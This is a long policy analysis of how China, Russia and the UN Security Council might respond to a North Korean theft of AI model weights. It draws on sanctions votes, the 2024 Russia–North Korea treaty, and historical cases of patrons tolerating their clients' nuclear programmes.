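China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, argued against further sanctions in the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022). He said that ten sanctions resolutions had not solved the problem, that Washington had not responded to North Korea's 2018 concessions, and that an oil cut would "sever a lifeline" during a COVID-19 outbreak. He also criticized American military alliances in Asia. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, called further sanctions a dead end and inhumane, and said the restrictions of 2016 and 2017 had mainly hurt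 ordinary North Koreans.

The humanitarian objection was serious, because North Korea had admitted to its first Covid-19 outbreak only two weeks earlier and had few medicines. But China and Russia had accepted much harsher measures in 2017. Zhang also said the Council should decide by consultation what action a launch required, although the 2017 resolution had specified further restrictions on petroleum. Washington's relations with both countries had worsened since 2017, and Russia had invaded Ukraine three months before the vote. The Biden administration was also offering talks without preconditions, so there was no American threat of war for sanctions to head off.

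### The hacking clauses that failed with it

The vetoed draft is the closest the Council has come to acting against North Korea's hackers. The UN Security Council's *Special Report of the United Nations Security Council* (2022) contains the full text. It would have:

- frozen the Lazarus Group's assets;
- banned countries from buying IT services from North Korea;
- called on governments to stop North Koreans from using their territory for hacking, for example by sending the hackers home and closing associated businesses;
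- made clear that the duty to send workers home applied whatever visa they held.

The last of these would have made it harder for Russia to justify admitting workers on student visas.

Security Council Report says the language on hacking had strong support among Council members, who changed it to make clear that the suggested measures were only examples. Zhang did not mention this language when he explained China's vote. The record doesn't show that China objected to the hacking clauses themselves, but China didn't try to save them.

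The annex on Lazarus listed Russian defence, energy and technology companies among the group's victims in 2020. Kaspersky, a Russian company, had described the same campaign the year before the vote. So Russia had at least heard the accusation from both Kaspersky and Washington when it vetoed sanctions on the group. The veto is a little more telling than Russia's inaction over WannaCry, though the vote was on a whole package and Russia objected to new sanctions of any kind.

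### How Russia ended the Panel of Experts

The Security Council had set up the Panel in 2009. Its eight members investigated breaches of the sanctions and reported to the Council, which renewed their mandate unanimously every year until 2024.

Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes what China and Russia wanted that year in return for renewing the Panel's mandate again. China asked for fewer reports and meetings, and for the sanctions committee to endorse each Panel report before the Council received it. The committee works by consensus, so any member, including China, could then have blocked a report.

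The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States can veto. Russia proposed that the sanctions expire each year unless the Council renewed them. Under that rule, a veto by either Russia or China would have ended all of them.

The Americans offered a compromise draft that lengthened the interval between meetings, as China had asked, made the Panel's midterm report confidential and promised a review of the sanctions within about a year. On 28 March, 13 members voted for the draft, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained. The Russian representative called the Panel "a weapon" of the West that analysed headlines and poor photographs, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The Chinese representative said that sanctions should not be "set in stone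 or be indefinite".

Lederer, in *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea*, connects the veto to Moscow's growing hostility to the West since it invaded Ukraine. But Russia had voted to renew the Panel in March 2023, more than a year into the war, so hostility alone doesn't explain the veto. Between that vote and the veto, North Korea began shipping large amounts of ammunition to Russia, and the Panel began to report on it. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to destroying a CCTV camera "to avoid being caught red-handed". He had an obvious interest in making that argument, but it fits the dates better than Russia's explanation does.

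China's abstention is harder to interpret. China did not vote yes, although it had got part of what it asked for, but it did not use its own veto to end the Panel either. It may have wanted to keep its distance from Russia's arms purchases without opposing Russia openly. Since Russia's veto was enough to end the Panel, China lost nothing by abstaining.

### The monitors who replaced the Panel

The panel's mandate ran out on 30 April 2024. By then, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the United States was looking for another way to monitor the sanctions. In October 2024 it launched the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team with South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands.

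Russian officials have dismissed the team as illegitimate because the Security Council did not create it. China has said less, but its general argument that sanctions and pressure won't solve the Korean problem gives it no reason to cooperate. The team can publish findings without the agreement of Chinese or Russian experts, which may be why its report on hackers and IT workers names so many Chinese and Russian companies. But experts from both countries usually helped draft the old Panel's reports when they described North Korean hacks. Beijing can now dismiss a similar finding as the work of the United States and ten of its partners.

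The Panel's absence would matter after a theft of model weights, because the Panel might have examined the evidence and given China a UN document to cite if it wanted to act. Washington and Beijing no longer have a body on North Korean sanctions whose findings both have agreed in advance to consider.

### What the powers said in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the US and Chinese leaders were on much warmer terms than in 2022, but they now said almost nothing together about North Korea. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House listed North Korea among the subjects the two had discussed but gave no details, though it was quite specific about Iran. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) notes that the lack of detail left open whether they still shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea.

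On 31 October, the day the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft, the North tested a warhead for a short-range ballistic missile. A Yonhap reporter reminded the Chinese foreign ministry that such tests break Security Council resolutions and asked for its view. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, urged the parties concerned to face the root of the Korean problem and pursue a political settlement, The Paper reports. She did not say whether this test had broken the resolutions, although China had voted for them. China might still condemn another nuclear test, since a short-range missile is far less alarming than a nuclear bomb.

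Xi, Putin and Trump issued their joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November. The text, in Global Times' *Full text* (2026), has four short points. The last repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention North Korea, denuclearisation, sanctions or hacking. EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) notes that the dialogue has no timetable.

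The three governments have made stronger promises before. In January 2022 they joined Britain and France in a statement with the same sentence about nuclear war, which Asahi Shimbun's *核保有5カ国の共同声明全文 「核戦争を決して戦ってはならない」* translates in full. It also called for preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons and promised to keep existing nonproliferation agreements. Less than five months later, China and Russia vetoed the sanctions on North Korea. The Shenzhen declaration is therefore weak evidence that they would act against the North now, although a dialogue on proliferation would give Washington a place to raise the subject.

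The declaration also calls respect for the immunities of state officials "of paramount importance", which could help North Korea's hackers. The three leaders were aiming at the International Criminal Court, but officers of the Reconnaissance General Bureau are also state officials, and Pyongyang could quote the sentence if another country arrested one.

### Would the conditions of 2017 return?

Every Security Council resolution that imposed sanctions on North Korea followed a nuclear test or a missile or rocket launch, and none followed a hack. In 2022, even a visible test was not enough to bring new sanctions.

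Fear of war helped produce agreement in 2017 but may not have been essential, since China and Russia also voted for strong sanctions in 2016, when Washington was making no comparable threats. Still, the toughest measures came in 2017, when an American attack seemed most likely. The powers could agree despite bad relations, such as those between Washington and Moscow in 2017, as long as none of them badly needed North Korea's help. That agreement ended when Russia needed North Korean ammunition.

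A theft of model weights would probably produce no public event. North Korea's nuclear tests shake the ground in the Chinese city of Yanji, but for evidence of a copied file China would depend on logs from an American company and on American intelligence. North Korea also announces its nuclear tests, because it wants other countries to fear its weapons, but it denies its hacks. The closest equivalent to a test would be a ransom demand with part of the weights attached, or an attack that investigators could trace to the stolen model. North Korea could avoid both by using the model quietly.

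Washington could try to recreate the fear of escalation by threatening to destroy the computers that held the copy. China might then see police action as the safer course, much as it apparently saw sanctions in 2017. But threatening a country with nuclear weapons would be dangerous, and the threat would be hard to believe from a president who responded to the Binance theft by saying he would talk to North Korea about it.

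Relations between Washington and Beijing are now the most favourable of the conditions that once allowed the Council to agree. The leaders meet often, their governments have a channel for AI incidents, and each side wants something from the other on trade. Russia is a less promising partner, and it could veto a resolution even if China abstained.

The Council would also be too slow to contain a stolen AI model, because a thief can copy one within hours. In 2017 it took eight days to adopt a resolution after the September test, with all 15 members willing to act, and about three weeks after the November launch. In 2022 the Americans negotiated for nine weeks and failed to get one. A resolution could still help later by making it harder for North Korea to rent computers or sell the model, so it would be worth drafting one before a theft.

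Much of the text for a presidential statement already exists in the 2022 draft resolution. The draft's clause on hackers only "calls upon" governments to stop North Koreans from using their territory, so it would lose very little force in a presidential statement. China and Russia said they voted against the draft because of its new sanctions and preferred a presidential statement, which would impose none. Washington could propose one now, with stolen AI models added to the clause, to test whether they meant it. China could hardly cite the humanitarian harm of sanctions as a reason to refuse.

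## Russia's 2024 treaty with North Korea

A presidential statement would need the agreement of Russia, North Korea's formal ally. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a Treaty on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024. It took effect on 4 December, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024). If China threatened to cut trade or expel workers after a theft of model weights, Kim could ask Moscow to make up some of the loss. He might also find a customer for the model in Russia.

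### What the treaty says

The treaty has 23 articles and no end date, but either country can leave with a year's written notice. TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024) is a complete English translation. It matches the Russian wording of the articles on defence and sanctions, which Konstantin Asmolov, a Korea specialist at the Russian Academy of Sciences, quotes in *Comments on the Conclusion of the Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Treaty* (2024).

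In Article 4, each country promises the other military and other help "with all means at its disposal" if an armed attack puts the other in a state of war. Like the promise in China's treaty with the North, this would not cover a theft, though it might cover an armed American response to one. Asmolov argues that help would not be automatic even then. The Soviet Union had made almost the same promise in 1961. When North Korea asked for help in January 1968, after seizing the American spy ship *Pueblo*, the Soviet foreign ministry replied that the Soviet Union would help only if North Korea was the victim of an unprovoked attack, the two countries consulted first, and the fight was not about reunifying Korea. An American attack in response to a North Korean theft might well count as provoked.

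The alliance's first military operation didn't depend on the treaty either. According to Nakagawa's *クルスク派兵によるロシアとの関係強化* (2025), Kim decided on 28 August 2024 to send troops to Russia's Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had captured, and the troops began leaving North Korea in October. The treaty was not yet in force, though North Korea cited it as a justification in April 2025. Russia could likewise help North Korea with a stolen AI model even if the treaty didn't require it to.

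Article 10 encourages joint research in several fields, including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. The Russian text also names AI. The clause doesn't commit either country to a particular project, and it partly conflicts with UN sanctions. Resolution 2321, which Russia voted for in the Security Council in November 2016, suspended scientific and technical cooperation with official North Korean researchers. In most fields, however, a government can exempt a project if it decides that the work won't help the North's nuclear or missile programmes and notifies the sanctions committee. Russia could still claim that an AI project was legal on those grounds.

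Article 16 of the treaty would be an obstacle to an investigation. It commits both countries to oppose unilateral sanctions, not to impose them on each other, and to reduce the effect of those imposed by others. They also promise to "limit the dissemination of information" that a third country could use to impose such sanctions. If the FBI asked who had rented a server in Vladivostok, Russia could refuse on the ground that the answer might lead to American sanctions.

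Asmolov points out that Article 16 does not cancel Security Council sanctions. In 2024 he expected Russia to keep observing them, and wrote that North Korean labourers arriving in Russia would be the first sign that it had stopped. By that test, Russia has stopped observing the sanctions. North Korea sought Russian visas for 8,000 workers in 2024. South Korea's spy agency believes about 5,000 military construction troops began moving to Russia in September 2025, according to The Independent's *North Korean and Russian military officials discuss further cooperation in Pyongyang*.

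In Article 18, the two countries promise to exchange information about crimes committed with computers. Interfax's *Russian, N. Korean prosecutor generals sign cooperation agreement in Pyongyang* (2024) reports that their chief prosecutors signed an agreement in July 2024 that covers crimes using digital currencies. Russia can therefore officially ask North Korea about a cryptocurrency theft, but the reply would come from the government accused of it. Article 18 also calls it unacceptable to limit a state's right to regulate its own part of the internet. North Korea could cite that provision if Russia cut the TransTeleCom link, although disconnecting a customer is not obviously the same as regulating the customer's network.

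Article 5 forbids each country from joining agreements directed against the other's security or "key interests". Moscow could use this as an excuse to stay out of a US–China ban on receiving stolen weights, even if the ban named no country.

### What has passed each way

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) is the most detailed account of the exchange up to April 2025. It attributes many of its claims to a single unnamed member government and marks some as only "believed", so some transfers are less certain than others.

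| Transfer | Best evidence | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Troops to Russia | Both governments admitted it in April 2025 | Confirmed |
| Ballistic missiles to Russia | Investigators identified North Korean debris in Ukraine | Confirmed, but the figure of at least 100 in 2024 comes from one government |
| Shells and rockets to Russia | Images of ships and containers, and ammunition found in Ukraine | Confirmed, but the quantities are estimates |
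| Fuel to North Korea | Satellite images of 43 tanker visits to a Russian terminal in 2024 | Very likely |
| At least one Pantsir air-defence vehicle to North Korea | One government | Reported |
| Data to improve North Korean missiles | One government | Reported |
| Rouble accounts for North Korean banks | One government | Reported |
| Jamming equipment to North Korea | The monitoring team calls it "believed" | Suspected |
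| AI chips or models in either direction | None known | No public evidence |

The fuel deliveries show how little Russia tells the UN. The tankers could have carried more than a million barrels between March and October 2024, at least twice the yearly limit. Governments reported only about 300,000 barrels to the sanctions committee for the whole year.

The bank accounts are in South Ossetia, a Russian-backed breakaway region of Georgia, where Chinese regulators have no power to close them. One of the two North Korean banks that reportedly use the accounts is Kwangson, which Ma Xiaohong allegedly helped from Dandong.

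Newer estimates of the exchange are larger. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) cites an estimate by the Open Source Centre, a British research group, that North Korea has shipped 8 million to 11 million rounds of ammunition since mid-2023. It also cites the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state-funded institute, which counts 21,000 personnel sent by December 2025. Seoul's earlier figures of about 15,000 troops and 5,000 construction troops, plus the 1,000 combat engineers that a senior Russian official announced in June 2025, add up to the same total, so the institute may be counting all three groups. About 2,000 North Koreans have died in the war, according to a South Korean estimate in Channels TV's *Russia, North Korea Agree 'Long-Term' Military Cooperation* (2026).

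INSS also estimates that the weapons and troops North Korea supplied between August 2023 and December 2025 were worth up to $14.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *How North Korea is supporting Putin’s war in Ukraine*. That upper estimate is more than the $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency that TRM Labs says North Korea has stolen since 2017. The institute thinks Russia has compensated North Korea for most of this support, or will do so, with sensitive military technology and precision parts. If Russia still owes much of that compensation, it could provide some of it as help with AI. Outsiders might not notice, because information about the two countries' technical cooperation is very hard to get, as Terauchi (2025) observes in *露朝軍事技術協力のゆくえ*.

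In April 2026 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in Pyongyang that the two countries were ready to sign a military cooperation plan for 2027 to 2031. By November, Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that Kim had suspended deliveries of missiles and shells. According to UNN's *Kim Jong Un suspended military aid to Russia*, Kim was angry that a Russian deputy foreign minister had offered to help ease relations between the two Koreas. Ukraine is fighting both countries and has a reason to publicise a quarrel between them, and the claim has no known independent confirmation.

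The two governments were still talking. Fakti.bg's *North Korea and Russia deepen economic cooperation* reports that their trade commission met in Pyongyang on 27 November and signed a protocol covering science and technology, without publishing details. Kim could have wanted the trade even if he had stopped the missiles.

### Russia as buyer, supplier or host

Russia's easiest option with a stolen model would be to accept a copy. The monitoring team reports that missiles and other sensitive cargo mostly travelled by rail or on Russian military aircraft. A disk could travel the same way without passing through China or over any network that American agencies might be watching.

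Russia has good reason to want a copy of a stolen American model. Its companies are not among the leading developers of frontier models, and some build on Chinese ones. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, based its T-Pro model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. A stolen American model could give Russia's spies and weapons designers a tool several months ahead of anything they could download. But Russia's own capable hackers might try to steal the weights directly, which limits how much North Korea could charge.

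Computing power would be worth more to North Korea than to most buyers of a model, and Russia would find it harder to provide. Yoon (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, lists energy, hardware and a shortage of data caused by closed networks among the main limits on the North's AI work. Russia has plenty of energy, but like North Korea it has to import advanced chips, and its own developers couldn't use any that it lent. Russia might spare a few servers, enough for a small group of AI agents, but probably not the hundreds that a large operation would need. It would also have good reason to keep the machines in Russia, where it could monitor the work and copy the model.

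Russia could supply North Korea with AI expertise at little expense. Asmolov writes that an agreement signed during the same visit as the treaty lets North Koreans study at Russian technical universities, including Phystech, one of the best. The Russian outlet RTVI has reported that North Korea sends AI specialists to Russia. Experts interviewed in NK News' *How North Korea could work with Russia to curtail internet* thought the two countries could develop AI tools together. Anyone trained this way could later help run or alter a stolen model, and until then the training would look like an ordinary academic exchange.

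Hosting the hackers would require the least change, since North Korean IT workers already live in Russia and some suspected hackers already use Russian internet addresses. The hackers could work from a military site alongside North Korean troops, where landlords and local police would not come across them, though there is no public evidence that any do. A Russian host would be well placed to demand a copy of whatever the hackers stole, so hosting could easily lead to sharing the model.

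Moscow also has reasons to be careful. Putin met Trump in Shenzhen in November, and being caught with an American company's weights could hurt his chances of getting what he wants from Washington. North Korean hackers have already broken into a Russian missile maker, and a better model would make them more dangerous to Russia. These concerns might stop Russia from equipping a large North Korean installation, but they are weaker reasons to turn down a copy of the model. Russia could use the copy in secret, and accepting it would leave Russia no worse off if North Korea already had the model.

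Russia might still want a stolen AI model from North Korea after the war in Ukraine ends. According to *Strategic Opportunism* (2026), by the Polish research institute PISM, a ceasefire could reduce or end the partnership in its present form. Russia would need fewer shells and might lose interest in most of what North Korea sells, but it would still be behind in AI.

### How much leverage China has left

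About 98 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade in 2025 was with China, according to Fakti.bg, citing the Associated Press. Trade statistics understate Russia's importance because they leave out the shells and soldiers North Korea sends it. If the South Korean institute's upper estimate is right, these were worth about $6 billion a year, more than twice North Korea's recorded trade with China in 2018. Analysts cited by Channels TV say Russia pays partly in money, food and energy, which are some of the things North Korea would need most if China cut it off.

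Russia probably couldn't replace the machinery and everyday goods that North Korea buys from China, at least not quickly. The new road bridge between Russia and North Korea, which opened in September 2026, can carry at most 300 vehicles a day. A Chinese threat to stop trade would therefore still be serious, but Kim could hold out longer than in 2017, when Russia voted for sanctions instead of helping him avoid them.

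Russia makes much less difference to what Chinese police can do. They can arrest a North Korean hacker in Shenyang and seize his disks without Beijing having to coerce Kim. Moscow couldn't get the disks back, though it could give the rest of the team somewhere else to work.

### Would Russia's role make China more lenient?

Competition with Moscow for influence over Kim could make Beijing reluctant to order such an arrest. Events since 2025 support this view. *北朝鮮の対外戦略再編と後継の可視化* (Kamoshita, 2026) finds that closer ties with Russia gave Pyongyang more diplomatic options and prompted a change in its relations with China, which had cooled. In September 2025 Kim stood with Xi and Putin at a parade in Beijing, and Xi visited Pyongyang the following June. North Korea seems to have gained attention from China because it could turn to Russia instead.

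The opposite argument is that the partnership worries China enough to push it towards Washington. North Korean troops in Europe and Russian weapons in North Korea give the United States, Japan and South Korea a reason to strengthen their forces near China. Most of the evidence for Chinese unease comes from 2024. Japan's Justice Ministry, reviewing that year, noted that North Korea treated Russia as an ally but spoke only of developing "friendship" with China. China showed no sign of joining the North against the United States, Japan and South Korea. It also sent some North Korean workers home that year and abstained when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN Panel of Experts.

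Asmolov, a scholar at a Russian state institute, saw no open displeasure in Beijing after the treaty. He notes that a joint Chinese and Russian statement in May 2024 had criticised the United States and its allies for military intimidation of the North. He also suggests that Moscow may have discussed the treaty with Beijing in advance. He may have been inclined to play down friction, but China's public position has stayed close to Russia's. Security Council Report says both countries still blame Washington and its allies for the tension and block the Council from responding to missile launches.

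China could easily have been uneasy about Russia without wanting to help the United States. It acted alone when it sent the workers home, and there is no known case of it joining an American operation against North Korea out of worry about Russia. Rivalry with Russia therefore better explains China's recent behaviour, although Xi may have courted Kim partly to improve his position before any new talks between Kim and Trump.

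A lasting quarrel between Kim and Putin would make it safer for China to press Kim. But it would also give China less reason to worry about their partnership, and Washington could no longer use that worry to win China's help.

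## How patrons have treated proliferation by their clients

Patrons have long been lenient with their clients, the weaker states they protect and supply, because of rivalry with other patrons, and China is not the only country to have done so. Several great powers have discovered that a client was trying to build a nuclear bomb. Some stopped the client, others ignored the effort, and a few helped. The United States has been the patron in more of these cases than China, so American conduct is a fair standard for judging Beijing's.

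### Shelter, help and bargains

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, counts 19 countries that have tried to develop nuclear weapons and ten that have succeeded (MIT, *A look at how countries go nuclear*). Three of the ten succeeded while a larger ally protected them, which Narang calls "sheltered pursuit". The United States protected Israel and Pakistan, and China protected North Korea. Each client seized a moment when its patron was distracted or had conflicting aims, according to Switzer (2024) in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review of Narang's book of the same name. Narang's model fits more than 85 per cent of the historical cases, but he built it from those same cases, and Switzer considers it a rule of thumb.

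Some patrons go further and supply the technology. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that countries are more likely to share sensitive nuclear technology when doing so would constrain an enemy, and less likely when it would threaten their own security. In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets*, he also argues that countries relying on a superpower for their security export less. He thinks North Korea might export more because it has no powerful protector to antagonise, but Narang says it could not have got the bomb without China's shelter. Both may be right, since China can shield North Korea from its enemies without controlling what it sells.

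Rabinowitz and Miller (2015), in *Keeping the bombs in the basement*, argue that people exaggerate how much the United States tolerated its clients' nuclear programs. They find that Washington tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from getting nuclear weapons, and when that failed, it bargained for limits such as no tests and no transfers to other countries. A reviewer of Rabinowitz's book, *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, describes the same bargains more critically, as turning a "blind eye" to clients that did not test.

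### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in 1972 at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European consortium that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These fast-spinning machines concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs use. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974, after India tested a nuclear device that May. Late that year he spent 16 days translating advanced centrifuge designs unsupervised. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

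The Dutch had become suspicious of Khan while he was still in the Netherlands. According to Laufer, American intelligence officials wanted to keep watching him and twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but a higher court overturned the verdict two years later because he had not received a proper summons.

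China helped Pakistan next. Khan obtained the blueprints of a bomb that China had tested in 1966, and State Department analysts concluded in 1983 that China was helping Pakistan produce material for bombs and possibly design them. American diplomats had asked Beijing about this in 1982 but got no clear answer, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington. Khan later claimed that China had also supplied weapons-grade uranium. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) treats a newspaper report based on his account as confirmation of old suspicions. China probably helped because of India, which had fought wars with both countries, so the case fits Kroenig's theory well.

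In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services were watching what he bought but missed that he had started to sell. By 1995 his network had sent Iran more than 2,000 centrifuge components and sub-assemblies. He visited North Korea at least 13 times and probably traded centrifuge technology for missile technology, though the dates and contents of those transfers are uncertain. Libya paid him more than $100 million. It also received plans for a nuclear weapon, reportedly with Chinese notes in the margins.

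Khan's network collapsed after October 2003, when Western governments intercepted the *BBC China*, a German ship carrying parts for 1,000 centrifuges to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December and began to disclose where it had bought the equipment. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said that no government official had authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. The Arms Control Association notes that there was no mention of confiscating his profits.

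Khan is unlikely to have acted entirely alone. Military officers from his laboratory travelled with him to North Korea, and defence programmes were exempt from Pakistan's normal export controls. Musharraf denied that the government had known. Pakistan never let American investigators question Khan in person, yet Washington accepted the arrangement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Father of Pakistani Bomb Sold Nuclear Secrets*, President Bush said that Musharraf had promised to share what he learned and that Pakistan would never again be a source of proliferation. The United States needed Pakistan for its war in Afghanistan, and that June named it a major non-NATO ally. Khan later retracted his confession and left house arrest in 2009.

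North Korea could copy Pakistan's approach after stealing model weights. It could blame one disobedient hacker, announce that it had punished him and keep the stolen weights. China could then accept Kim's assurance as Washington accepted Musharraf's, and American officials would have weak grounds to complain.

### Why Washington tolerated Pakistan's bomb

American policy towards Pakistan changed several times while Pakistan's aim stayed the same. The National Security Archive (2011) describes how the United States and Britain secretly pressed other governments in the late 1970s to block Pakistan's nuclear purchases. In April 1979 President Carter cut off economic and military aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American weapons to the Afghan rebels. Carter agreed to waive the sanctions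 as long as Pakistan didn't test a bomb, and Congress later gave President Reagan a five-year waiver. Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* reports that China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had encouraged Washington to support Pakistan despite its nuclear programme.

The United States granted its waivers knowing about Pakistan's nuclear program. In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about his nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. In December Reagan himself told Zia that Pakistan must not assemble or test a bomb, pass on the technology or break international safeguards, according to the National Security Archive.

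The clearest test came in July 1987, when American customs officers arrested Arshad Pervez, who was trying to buy a special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges. US law required the president to cut aid to any government whose agents did this. A State Department intelligence memo concluded that the buying network could not exist without the Pakistani government's "approval, protection, and funding". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the US arms-control agency, wanted to stop the aid, but the State Department worried that this would weaken Reagan in talks with Moscow over Afghanistan. In January 1988 Reagan found that the law applied but waived it on national security grounds, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

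Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush had certified to Congress that Pakistan had no bomb, but Bush stopped doing so in October 1990, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reports. US aid then ended again. Pakistan had moved closer to a bomb by then, which made its progress harder for Bush to deny. But Washington had enough evidence to act in 1987 and didn't. The dates strongly suggest that US tolerance of the program depended on how much the United States needed Pakistan.

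Reagan's limits also worked unevenly. Pakistan held no nuclear test until 1998, and then only after India had tested. But Khan is thought to have made his centrifuge deal with Iran in 1987, about five years after Reagan told Zia not to transfer the technology. A test would have been obvious and ended Pakistan's aid, whereas a sale could stay secret. China would have the same difficulty if it let North Korea keep a stolen model but forbade selling it.

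### Seoul and Taipei

The United States was much firmer with South Korea. In 1970 it decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops there, and President Park Chung-hee, doubting that the Americans would stay, started a secret nuclear weapons programme. By late 1974 Washington knew he was negotiating to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American intelligence thought he could have a bomb by 1980, according to *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017).

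South Korean officials said the French plant was for research and too small for weapons. An American diplomat replied that a year's uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The South Korean ambassador admitted the point was "devastating". US officials also proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in credits for a nuclear power station, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, supported the American position, and a French official said Paris wouldn't object to a cancellation if the French company recovered its costs. Park Chung Hee gave up the plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

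The United States had to monitor Taiwan's nuclear programme for longer. American officials confronted Taiwan's government over suspicious research in 1976, 1977 and 1978 and sent inspectors into its laboratories. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised each time to comply, but complained that few other countries would tolerate such treatment. The CIA also recruited agents inside the programme. In January 1988 the deputy director of the main research institute disappeared with his family, and American officials soon found that Taiwan had broken its earlier promises by building a facility there. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how they made Taiwan dismantle the facility and shut down its research reactor.

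South Korea and Taiwan both depended on American protection and had no other patron to turn to. Washington also had its own reasons to worry, since a South Korean bomb might have drawn American troops into a war and a Taiwanese one could have wrecked the new relationship with Beijing.

### China's pressure on North Korea

North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Soon afterwards, oil reportedly stopped flowing through the pipeline from China for three days. Diplomatic sources cited in Dawn's *China 'snubs' North Korea* (2003) said the stoppage followed a blunt Chinese warning to stop provocations over nuclear weapons, but the official explanation was a technical fault.

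Sources disagree even on the month in which China's oil supply to North Korea stopped. The Mail & Guardian's *China cuts oil supply to North Korea* (2003) puts the stoppage in early March, just after a North Korean missile test. A Japanese newspaper report, relayed in Derbyshire's *Will China Help With Nk?*, puts it in February and mentions "repairs". If China stopped the oil on purpose, fear of an American attack is a plausible reason. The Christian Science Monitor's *Watching Iraq, China begins to lean on North Korea* links China's pressure to the US doctrine of pre-emptive war, which Washington was about to apply in Iraq.

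In April 2005 the American envoy Christopher Hill asked China for another "technical" interruption. Chinese officials refused, saying it would damage the pipeline, according to China Daily's *China rejects request to cut off N. Korea oil* (2005). Hotta (2013), a Japanese scholar, also writes that technical problems prevent China from adjusting the flow. If so, a deliberate stoppage in 2003 would have been risky, which makes it more believable that the pipeline was shut for repairs. But China would also have reason to claim it couldn't adjust the flow if it didn't want to use its leverage.

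China responded more openly to North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. It condemned the test in unusually harsh terms and five days later voted for UN sanctions, after the Americans had accepted a text that did not authorise force. But China objected to inspecting North Korean cargo and kept up most of its trade. Its customs data showed no crude oil exports to North Korea in February 2013, the month of the third test, and some people suspected this was a punishment. It was the first month without exports in a year (Washington Times, 2013), so they had apparently fallen to zero before when there was no test to punish.

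### The reactor in Syria

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had designed. Narang thinks Syria was within weeks of finishing it. This is the closest precedent for North Korea selling a dangerous technology, and neither Washington nor Beijing punished it much for the sale.

Israel had shown the Americans photographs of the reactor that spring, a few weeks after Washington reached a disarmament deal with North Korea. Bush declined to bomb the site and kept negotiating with Pyongyang. His administration did not publish its evidence until April 2008, and that October it took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The administration put a possible agreement on North Korea's own weapons ahead of punishing the sale.

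There is no public record of China penalising North Korea over the reactor in Syria, although any help North Korea gave with it after October 2006 would have broken the ban on nuclear exports that China had just voted for. It is unclear when China learned of the project. In 2011, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted to refer Syria to the Security Council over the reactor. China and Russia voted against the referral.

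### When patrons act

A patron seems more likely to stop its client's programme, rather than tolerate it, if the patron learns of it early, feels threatened itself, has leverage it can use without too much harm to its own interests, and has no rival that could replace it as patron. The table gives one point for each of these four conditions that is met and half a point for each that is partly met.

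| Patron and case | Knew early | Threatened itself | Affordable leverage | No rival patron | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and South Korea, 1974–76 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ | Stopped |
| US and Taiwan, 1976–88 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 3½ | Stopped after repeated pressure |
| China and North Korea's bomb, 2003–06 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 3 | Brief pressure and sanctions; the bomb survived |
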